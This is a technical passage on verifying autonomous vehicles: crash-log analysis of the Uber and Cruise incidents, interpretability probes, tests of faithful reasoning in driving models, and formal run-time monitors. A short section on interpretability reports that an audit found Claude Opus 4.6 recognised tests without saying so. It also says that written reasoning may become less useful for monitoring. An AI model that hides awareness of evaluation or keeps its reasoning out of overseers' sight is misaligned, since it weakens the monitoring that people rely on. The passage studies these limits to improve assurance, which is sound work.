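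Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a check for broken hardware would have found nothing. The object list did contain a useful warning, because an object that the software repeatedly predicted would stay still kept moving across the road, but nothing on board acted on that contradiction. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's setup disabled it in autonomous mode, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

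The factory-fitted recorders would have been a poor substitute for Uber's log. They saved only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. A recorder triggered by sharp deceleration can also miss a fatal collision with a pedestrian. The airbag module's threshold was a loss of 7 mph in one second, but the car lost only about 2 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. The module reacted a second later, when it misclassified a further contact with her as the car running off the road.

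Uber also had a camera pointed at the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down towards the centre console 23 times. The company could have used such footage to check on its operators after each trip, but the NTSB found that it rarely did.

### Running the log again

Uber played the log back for investigators to show them what the car had recorded. A stronger test is to feed the recorded sensor data into the software and have it recompute everything. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber did this with a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time of impact.

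That is an improvement, but Uber had changed the software after learning how this crash happened, and it ran the test itself. The result doesn't show how the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

Before testers rerun a log on new software, they should check that the old software reproduces the original decisions. Exact replay requires the same sensor data, arriving in the same order and at the same intervals. It also requires the same program, network weights, settings, map and random numbers, and the same internal state at the start, including the positions already stored for each object. A log that begins in the middle of a drive often lacks that state.

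Timing can change the result of a replay even when the data are complete. A planner usually takes the newest object list available, so if the replay computer runs a few milliseconds faster, the planner may use a newer list. Rounding can also change the result, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions therefore matters. For example, in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and may not use the same order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change an object's classification if its score lies almost exactly on the boundary between "bicycle" and "other". In Uber's original software, such a change would also have erased the object's history.

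Testers can measure how much a replay differs from the original run by replaying the log on the unchanged software and comparing the new object lists with the recorded ones. If the lists differ, then a new version may not be the cause of every difference that testers see when they replay the log on it.

Even an exact replay cannot show how new decisions would change the vehicle's motion, as Hobbs and colleagues noted for spacecraft. In the rerun, the September 2018 version braked more than 4 seconds before impact, but the sensor data after that point still came from a car that had not braked. The rerun is therefore reasonable evidence of when the new software would detect the pedestrian and first brake, but not of where the car would stop.

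### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in its lane and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her forward about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) later published a redacted investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merged the published timelines to see what information the car could have had at each moment.

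The Cruise car started tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner compared predicted paths only with the car's own route, so it did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and tracking then became intermittent. The Cruise car eventually braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

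The collision software used the woman's last tracked position to work out where the impact had occurred. The car's lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's position and the car set off again after about a twentieth of a second.

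Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault. The woman's legs were visible in the left-hand camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended when a check for vehicle faults happened to respond to the person under the car. It detected a mismatch in wheel rotation, which put the car into a degraded state and made it stop. Otherwise, Cruise's pull-over routine could have continued for up to 100 feet.

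Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without permission from remote staff, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably struck and then disappeared. This is persuasive because it requires no better sensors. A rule could keep the car still when it detects an impact and a pedestrian it was tracking disappears, though this would cause some unnecessary stops in traffic.

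Koopman and Exponent disagree more about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane, would have been just early enough. Yet it concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, because the car was then more than 20 metres from the point of impact and needed less than 7 metres to stop, including the delay in its brakes.

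The rest of the recording infrastructure also performed badly. Within seconds, the car sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision. Cruise soon had a 14-second video too, but neither showed the dragging. The full 45-second video from nine cameras became available at 2:14 a.m., after Cruise had returned the car to its premises, but nobody was notified until all the car's other data had been processed at 6:28 a.m. An engineer worked out from data sent to the remote centre that the car had moved again, and posted this in an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. By then, Cruise had already issued a press release that omitted the dragging.

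### What the law requires

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving to make safety-relevant data available for oversight. A parallel UN technical regulation also includes such a recorder, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft. China's mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026.

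According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN requirements state that the recorder must log the time of events such as switching the driving system on or off, leaving the operational domain or starting a fallback response. Around triggers such as collisions, it must also save a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors. A correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed making images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

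These data help establish whether a human or the software was driving, but they may not explain why the software acted as it did. At Tempe, the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so a log of events alone would have shown a human in control. Images alone would also have misled investigators, because the woman becomes visible in the forward video only about 2 seconds before impact, although the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier. To diagnose the crash, investigators needed the system's changing classifications of the woman and the paths it predicted for her.

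The proposed image window is long enough for Tempe but not for San Francisco. In San Francisco, the woman stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the car's impact. If that impact were the only trigger, the images would start after she stepped into the crosswalk and end 1.8 seconds before the car finally came to rest.

A recorder can also miss brief events if it samples too slowly. In March 2026 the UN working group adopted a rate of ten samples a second for the next stage of its rules on event data recorders, a related device that records a vehicle's motion in a crash. The Cruise car's first stop was short enough to fall between two such samples. The group was still discussing near misses and said the concept needed clarification.

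*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European automotive suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that the rules already risk requiring excessive data retention, which would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a fair objection to keeping all the video, but a much weaker one to keeping object lists. Even uncompressed, 14 seconds of video from eight cameras takes up only about 10 gigabytes.

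### Security and the limits of a log

A detailed log is also useful to an attacker. Porter and colleagues warn that someone who can read it may be able to reverse-engineer part of the system, and that someone who can write to it could corrupt the data used for training and evaluation. Encryption helps prevent unauthorized reading. To make tampering detectable, the recorder can store with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, then sign the latest code with a secret key. If someone later alters an entry, the codes or the signature will no longer match. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the software that writes the entries.

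It also does not stop the log's owner from choosing what to show. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and kept showing it for hours after its leaders knew about the dragging.

The Department of Defense guidebook lists the volume of data among the drawbacks of cognitive instrumentation. This drawback is easy to underestimate after Tempe. Investigators condensed a 39-minute drive into a short table, but they knew which seconds to examine. Testers looking for a fault that has not yet caused a crash do not know which part of the log to examine, and would need software to search it.

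The Tempe log also supports the guidebook's warning that such readings may not explain an AI component's behavior. Investigators could see that the classification changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle" and work out how each change affected the predicted path, but they could not tell from the labels what in the lidar data had caused the changes.

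## Measuring what happens inside a neural network

To find out what caused a network's output to change, engineers have to examine the calculations between its input and output. A network consists of layers. For each input, every layer calculates a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Activations change with every camera frame, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

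Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, has about 10 billion weights, and a person reading one per second would need more than 300 years to read them all. A person could read a handful of weights quickly, but Haugh and colleagues warned that so few might explain too little. They added that different people need different explanations. A developer diagnosing a fault can work with a complicated explanation, but a commander needs a simpler one.

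### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* highlights the parts of an input that most affect a chosen output. The simplest kind uses gradients. Engineers choose an output, such as the strength of braking, and calculate, for each pixel, how much that output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, does this for every pixel in one backward pass. The engineers then colour each pixel by the size of its gradient and lay the result over the camera image.

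Gradients can be misleading because they describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose a network's braking output is min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if it detects legs and b is 1 if it detects a head. When it detects both, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A slight change to either a or b has no effect on the output, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the car is braking because of the person.

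*Integrated gradients* avoids this by fading in the real image from a blank one and averaging the gradients along the way. In the example, the output rises until the image is half faded in and then stays at 1, so legs and head each score 0.5. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and the blank image. If the blank image is black, black pixels always score zero, so the method misses any contribution from a pedestrian's black clothes.

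A worse problem is that some maps depend little on what the classifier's later layers have learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recalculated the maps at each step. This destroys what the classifier learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative values to get a crisper picture, barely changed as the later layers were randomized. They still outlined the object, much as a simple edge detector would.

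An engineer who saw such an outline around a pedestrian might be reassured, but a network that could no longer recognise pedestrians would produce nearly the same picture. Even a map that passes the randomisation test may not be enough. For the car that failed at the cliff, a map might have highlighted the kerb without showing whether the network was using the kerb's height, its colour or the gutter beside it.

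A more direct check is to remove the highlighted object and run the network again. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on three driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, although they picked the objects from the models' written explanations instead of from maps. They traced each object through the video from every camera that showed it, then used an image-editing model to fill in the background. Shadows and reflections can reveal that an object was removed, so they excluded scenes where such traces remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's taillights.

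Researchers edited scenes to delete 157 objects that Alpamayo-1.5 had named in its explanations, 164 named by its sibling Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by a model called AutoVLA. None of the new explanations treated the deleted object as still present. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on the image, but the planned paths did not always follow the new explanations.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from a network's activations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes the procedure for the robot model π0.5. Engineers run recorded observations through the model, save the activations at each layer, and pair them with labels for the feature they want to predict. To detect obstacles, for example, they would label each scene 1 if something blocks the lane and 0 otherwise. Without changing the network, they then fit a linear function w·z + b, where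 z is the list of activations and w and b are the fitted values, and test it on new scenes.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a probe of this kind on Alpamayo-1.5. It tested the model on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. The probe's area under the curve was 0.998, meaning that it scores a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle, and in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, the model failed to avoid it.

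Both results can be true because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The camera image shows the obstacle, and the early layers pass on much of the image. For example, a network might have just two activations, one that is 1 when an obstacle is present and another that holds the car's recent speed. If the planned path depends only on the speed, a probe can detect every obstacle even though the car doesn't brake for any of them.

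Alpamayo-1.5 responded to obstacles, but too weakly. Cercola and colleagues took 120 clips of real driving and removed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed how far ahead it planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another 273 real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object ahead (0.009). The simulated pairs are better evidence than this second correlation, because most of the objects in the real scenes were cars parked at the kerb, which the driver had no need to brake for.

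The researchers also checked whether the model could brake. Its path generator starts with random numbers and refines them in steps, so at each step they nudged the path towards stopping short of the obstacle, whose exact position they supplied. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% with no change to the weights. In a simulator where the model could replan as it approached a stopped car, the nudge reduced collisions from 13 to none across 24 scenes that required braking. The network could therefore represent the obstacle and generate a safe path, but the representation had only a weak influence on the path.

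#### Changing the activations

None of those experiments altered the activations that the probe reads, and Cercola and colleagues treat their probe only as evidence that the information is available. To test whether the network uses it, engineers can erase it and see whether the action changes:

z′ = z − ((w·z)/(w·w)) w

For example, if z = (5, 2) and w = (2, 1), then w·z = 12 and w·w = 5. Subtracting 2.4w from z gives z′ = (0.2, −0.4), and w·z′ = 0. After this edit, the probe gives every scene the same score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses the same kind of erasure to check probes that predict a robot's actions.

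Neither outcome is conclusive. If the action stays the same, the probe may have missed a second copy of the information in the network. If the action changes, it may be because the edited activations are unlike any the network normally produces.

*Activation patching* reduces the second problem by copying activations from one real run into another. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses it to test what particular activations represent. Suppose engineers tell a robot to pick up a cup on its left, with a bowl on its right. In a second run, they swap the objects and tell it to pick up the bowl, so it reaches left in both runs. They then copy some activations from the second run into the first. If those activations represent which object to pick up, the robot should now reach right, for the bowl. If they represent where to reach, it should still reach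 left.

Patching takes a separate run for every location that engineers want to test, so a large model can require many runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from gradients, so it has the same weakness as a gradient map when an output has levelled off. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares these estimates with real patching in several robot models to find out which models they are reliable for.

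Engineers can also amplify activations. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that activating neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow" changed how robots moved, in simulation and on a real UR5 arm. So those neurons can influence motion, but the robot may not rely on them in normal use.

A probe is a learning-enabled component, so it can fail in the same ways as other such components. The obstacle probe from the first simulator stopped working on images from the second, which looked different. After retraining, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road, but it was worse at telling a stopped car from one driving ahead. An engineer who had tested it only against empty roads would have thought it was detecting hazards.

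### Written reasoning

Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA are *vision-language-action models*, which turn images and instructions into actions. Many such models output an explanation before acting. Alpamayo-1.5 outputs a single sentence, for example that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and a second network then generates the path. The explanation is convenient for testers because anyone can read it.

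*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model reaches its decision. Reasoning can have one property without the other. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that some models generate the reasoning text and the car's path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. The text may then be sensible and even correct but have no effect on the car.

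Manalu and colleagues tested this by letting each model write its explanation, editing that explanation, and having the model generate a path from the edited version with the same images and random seed. In some runs they deleted the explanation, and in others they rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured the average distance between the new path and the original, then subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase, because any new wording can shift the path a little. For scale, they compared the result with the change from blanking the cameras.

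They also checked, without any editing, whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" produced a path that ended on that side.

| Model and dataset | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Paths that went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | About 0% | Too few to judge |
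| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | About 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

*Effects are percentages of the change in path from blanking the cameras.*

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well but mostly does not cause it, since rewriting the stated decision changes the path less than deleting the text altogether. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to the content of its text, but the stated direction was right less than half the time, about as often as a random guess. Each model does well on one of these tests, so a developer who ran only that test could overrate the model.

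The comparison of directions may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their sentences often describe small nudges within a lane, and on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up on the right. In the editing test, if the edited text describes a clear road while the camera shows a pedestrian, it is safer for the car to ignore the text. But then engineers can't treat the text as the reason for what the car does.

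Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap between the explanations and the driving plan without editing any text. In simulation, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the car, first in line with the lane and then across it. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

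The problem appears in many models. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at predicting how the car's path should change.

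Training can improve faithfulness somewhat. Foutter and colleagues report that their method raised faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on path accuracy alone, and driving performance remained competitive.

#### Checking the model's own account

Haugh and colleagues argued in 2018 that engineers must verify a system's reports about itself, and must look inside the system to do so. The first claim has held up well. In the broadside scenes, an engineer who trusted Alpamayo-1.5's explanations would have expected it to stop almost every time.

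Manalu and colleagues exposed the mismatch without interpreting the model's activations. They changed the text or the images and watched the path. This required only a place to insert the edited text, much like inserting a false object list between perception and planning. Internal measurements are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. When the vehicle was in line with the lane, only about a tenth of the explanations called for a stop, and an engineer might have concluded that the model had not detected the vehicle. The probe results suggest that the model's visual layers usually represent such obstacles, so better cameras would probably not solve the problem.

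Unfaithful text can still contain useful information. In a separate test, Cercola and colleagues used a probe to decide when the car needed help braking, and the probe caught 71% of those cases. Adding the written explanation as a second trigger raised the detection rate to 87%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 11% to 18%. With a better probe, adding the text raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point and the false alarm rate by almost 17 points.

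### The state of interpretability

The most ambitious way to close the gap would be to work out a network's complete mechanism. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years attempting this for language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a full account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

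Translating a model's activations into ordinary language has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model together, one to describe activations in writing and the other to reconstruct them from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some tests as tests without saying so in its written output.

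The 2018 argument applies to the translator because it is also a learned system that produces plausible explanations. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations already feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

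All of this evidence comes from language models, not vehicles. Some of it may carry over, because many vision-language-action models contain a language model, and engineers could try the same translation there. But Alpamayo-1.5 generates its path in a separate network, and its failures arose in the connection between its perception and that path. A two-second translation is fast enough for investigating a log, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 30 metres before a run-time monitor could use it.

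## Writing limits that a monitor can check

A monitor on a moving car needs a condition that it can evaluate in milliseconds from quantities the car measures. To derive this condition, engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting the car ahead. They write a requirement in ordinary language, for example that the car must keep far enough back to stop in time if the car ahead brakes hard, and then turn it into a formula over the gap and the two cars' speeds.

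Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a wingman flying in formation with a lead aircraft at the same altitude. The hazard is a collision, and the requirement is that the aircraft never come within 30 metres of each other. With the leader at (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the formula is

√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

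The formula leaves out altitude on the assumption that the aircraft fly level with each other. If the wingman passed 200 metres above the leader, a monitor using this formula would raise a false alarm, so engineers need to record the assumption along with the formula.

Brat and Pai recommend deriving a monitor's limits from system requirements and safety analyses, after domain experts have validated the requirements and assumptions. Every variable in a limit's formula must be observable, and the monitor must confirm that its inputs are valid and trusted. Engineers should also be able to trace each requirement to the monitor's code, to find unmonitored hazards, and trace the code back to a requirement, to find checks that no requirement justifies.

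A requirement that a monitor can check may still not cover the hazard. For example, a monitor could have confirmed that Cruise's planner compared every predicted path with the car's own route, but still have missed the predicted collision between the Nissan and the woman.

### Limits on the operational domain

Approval may restrict a car to certain streets, speeds and weather. Some of these conditions are hard to measure, so engineers have to choose a measurable substitute. The figures below are illustrative.

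| Condition in the approval | What the monitor can check | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped streets only | Estimated position is inside the map's boundary | Tall buildings can distort satellite positions |
| Up to 50 km/h | Wheel speed is at most 13.9 m/s | A locked wheel reads zero while the car slides |
| No heavy rain | Rain sensor reads below a threshold | Spray from a lorry looks like rain |
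| Enough grip to brake at 4 m/s² | Estimated friction is above a threshold | The estimate is poor until the car brakes or turns hard |

Some of these limits need a margin, because a car that reacts only once the rain is heavy has already left its operational domain and still has to find somewhere to stop. Brat and Pai also want engineers to verify that the operational domain they assumed when designing the monitor matches the one where it will run. For example, a friction threshold set with summer tyres may be wrong in winter.

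### States from which the car can still recover

A car can satisfy every safety rule at one moment and still be certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 mph. Because the car has not yet hit the wall, it is in the *constraint set*, which contains every state that currently satisfies the safety rules. But it is outside the *safe set*, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.

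A *barrier function* is a function of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v with brakes that slow it at a rate b, one such function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

The second term is the stopping distance, which is 18.75 m at 15 m/s with braking of 6 m/s². At 25 m from the wall, h is 6.25 m. At 15 m, h is −3.75 m, even though the car has not yet hit the wall. A monitor that checked only whether d was above zero would not raise an alarm until the car hit the wall.

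Engineers must also show that the controller keeps the car inside the set. Under mild mathematical conditions, they only need to show that h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. When the car brakes at rate b, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by v metres per second, so h stays constant. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the formula uses 6 m/s², the calculated stopping distance shrinks two-thirds as fast as the gap, so h becomes negative.

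The safe set therefore depends on the backup controller. One that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop the car within 25 m, but one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 28 m.

For complicated machines, the safe sets that engineers can write as a formula are often far smaller than necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the backup controller from the current state instead. The state is safe if the simulated machine stays within its limits until it reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as standing still. This avoids mapping the whole safe set, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

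### A minimum following distance

A car ahead is harder to deal with than a wall because its driver may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived a minimum following distance for this case. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The distance is

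d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time before the rear car brakes | 0.5 s |
| a_max,accel | Most that the rear car accelerates during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| a_min,brake | Least that the rear car brakes afterwards | 4 m/s² |
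| a_max,brake | Most that the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. The rear car covers 10.25 m during the response time, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car never hits the front car from behind if it starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than a_max,brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the rule and derives monitors from the formal model. A monitor can use the gap minus the safe distance, d_min, much like a barrier function. A slightly negative value does not make a crash certain, because d_min already includes the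 response time and the front car may not brake at all.

#### When the inputs are wrong

The proof assumes the gap is known. Suppose the true gap is 38 m, which is 2.4 m too short. A sensor that overstates it by 10% reports 41.8 m, so the monitor calculates that the car has 1.4 m to spare and raises no alarm.

If engineers are confident that the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 10%, they can require a measured gap of 1.1 × 40.4 ≈ 44.4 m. The monitor will then raise a false alarm whenever an accurate sensor measures a gap between 40.4 and 44.4 m. This correction can still fail because, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, filtering makes a run of wildly wrong measurements less likely but never impossible.

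The braking figures are uncertain too. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 45.4 m. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it rises to 58.8 m. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would give 65.4 m, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. Regulation would clarify which values a careful car may use, but a front car fitted with better brakes or grippier tyres could still brake harder than the set value.

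Koopman and colleagues also found cases that the formula does not cover, because it compares only the positions where the two cars come to rest. Suppose we swap the braking figures in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and it gains 1.9 m before their speeds match, so it needs at least that much room. The original proof remains valid because it assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, but its formula does not hold for every pair of cars. Koopman and colleagues provide an extended version.

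A following distance that is safe on an icy hill would be far too long on a flat, dry road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational domain into small regions, each with strict bounds on conditions such as friction and slope, so that engineers can prove the following-distance rule within each region. This division is sensible, but the main remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. A car that mistakes black ice for a wet road will still follow too closely.

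### Rules about stretches of time

The distance rule applies at each instant, but another driver can break it by cutting in. A fairer requirement might be that the car restores the gap within two seconds. Engineers can write both rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what measured quantities must do over stretches of time. Let m be the gap minus d_min:

- always (m ≥ 0)
- always (eventually within two seconds (m ≥ 0))

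The second rule requires that, at every moment, the margin is not negative at some point in the next two seconds, counting the moment itself. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) derives both operators from a more basic one, "until". "Eventually A" means that a trivially true statement holds until A does, and "always A" means that "not A" never happens.

The logic also has a *robustness score*, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule or how badly it has broken one. For the rule m ≥ 0, the score is m. "Always" takes the lowest score in its period, and "eventually" takes the highest. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) explains that a positive score means the run satisfies the rule and a negative score means it does not.

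Suppose the car measures margins of 6.0, 3.5, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.8 m, one second apart. The score for the "always" rule is the lowest margin, −0.4 m, so the car has broken that rule by 40 cm. For the recovery rule, the monitor takes the highest margin in the two seconds from each reading. From the fourth reading, that maximum is at least 0.8 m, because the fifth reading falls within the two seconds. The car has therefore kept the recovery rule so far.

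A score of −0.4 could come from one bad reading or from a minute of driving too close, because "always" keeps only the worst value. If a rule covers both distance and speed, the monitor may take the lower of 0.5 m and 2 m/s, which is meaningless unless engineers first put the two on a common scale.

On the road, the monitor has to evaluate a run before all the readings arrive. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) replaces the single score with an interval containing every score that is still possible. If the "always" rule covers five readings, the final score after three readings could still be anything up to 1.2. The fourth reading lowers that limit to −0.4, so the monitor can report a violation without waiting for the fifth.

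*mstlo* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that can calculate these intervals, report as soon as the outcome is certain, or wait for all the relevant data. Early reporting helps little when the recovery rule fails, because the monitor has to wait the full two seconds to be sure that the gap has not recovered. At 20 m/s the car travels 40 m in that time, which is one reason to forecast violations as well as detect them.

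### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor observes only the part of a run that has already happened. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), Bollig describes monitors with three possible verdicts: true if the rule will hold however the run continues, false if it will fail however the run continues, and undecided otherwise. Once the verdict is true or false, it never changes.

| Rule for a run with no fixed end | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
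|---|---|---|
| The car never hits anything | No | Yes |
| The car eventually reaches the depot | Yes | No |
| The car acknowledges every stop request within two seconds | No | Yes |
| The car eventually acknowledges every stop request | No | No |

The last rule requires the car to eventually acknowledge every request, and no finite run can show whether it does. A car that has left a request unacknowledged for an hour could still acknowledge it, and a car that has acknowledged every request so far could still ignore the next one forever. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) notes that this is true of rules of this form. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because a single late acknowledgement then permanently violates the rule.

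*Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) advises engineers to check whether a rule is monitorable before they build a monitor for it. A rule is *strongly monitorable* if a definite verdict always remains possible, and *weakly monitorable* if at least one run leads to a definite verdict. For example, the rule "the car either starts in test mode or eventually acknowledges every stop request" is only weakly monitorable, because the verdict is immediately true if the car starts in test mode and otherwise stays undecided forever.

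Engineers also cannot simply combine the verdicts on the parts of a rule to get a verdict on the whole rule. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, discuss a case equivalent to "the brake light is on at some point, or it is off at some point". This is certain to be true before the run begins, but neither half has been decided yet. They solve this by finding the set of runs that settles each part, then combining those sets. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

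A verdict can also stay undecided because the monitor cannot observe enough. Bollig gives an example of a system whose faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another example, the fault always becomes visible eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes.

### Limits on perception

A natural requirement for perception is that the car detects every pedestrian within 50 m, but a monitor cannot check this on the road because it has no true labels to compare with the detections.

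Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and their movements, while a camera supplies pixels, so something like an object list has to connect the two. They warn against treating this list as ground truth and propose a written contract for the interface. The contract defines the units, how long each detection remains valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which the detector should be reliable. When those conditions fail, the detector should report "unknown". A monitor can check parts of this contract without true labels, for example by rejecting a detection that is too old.

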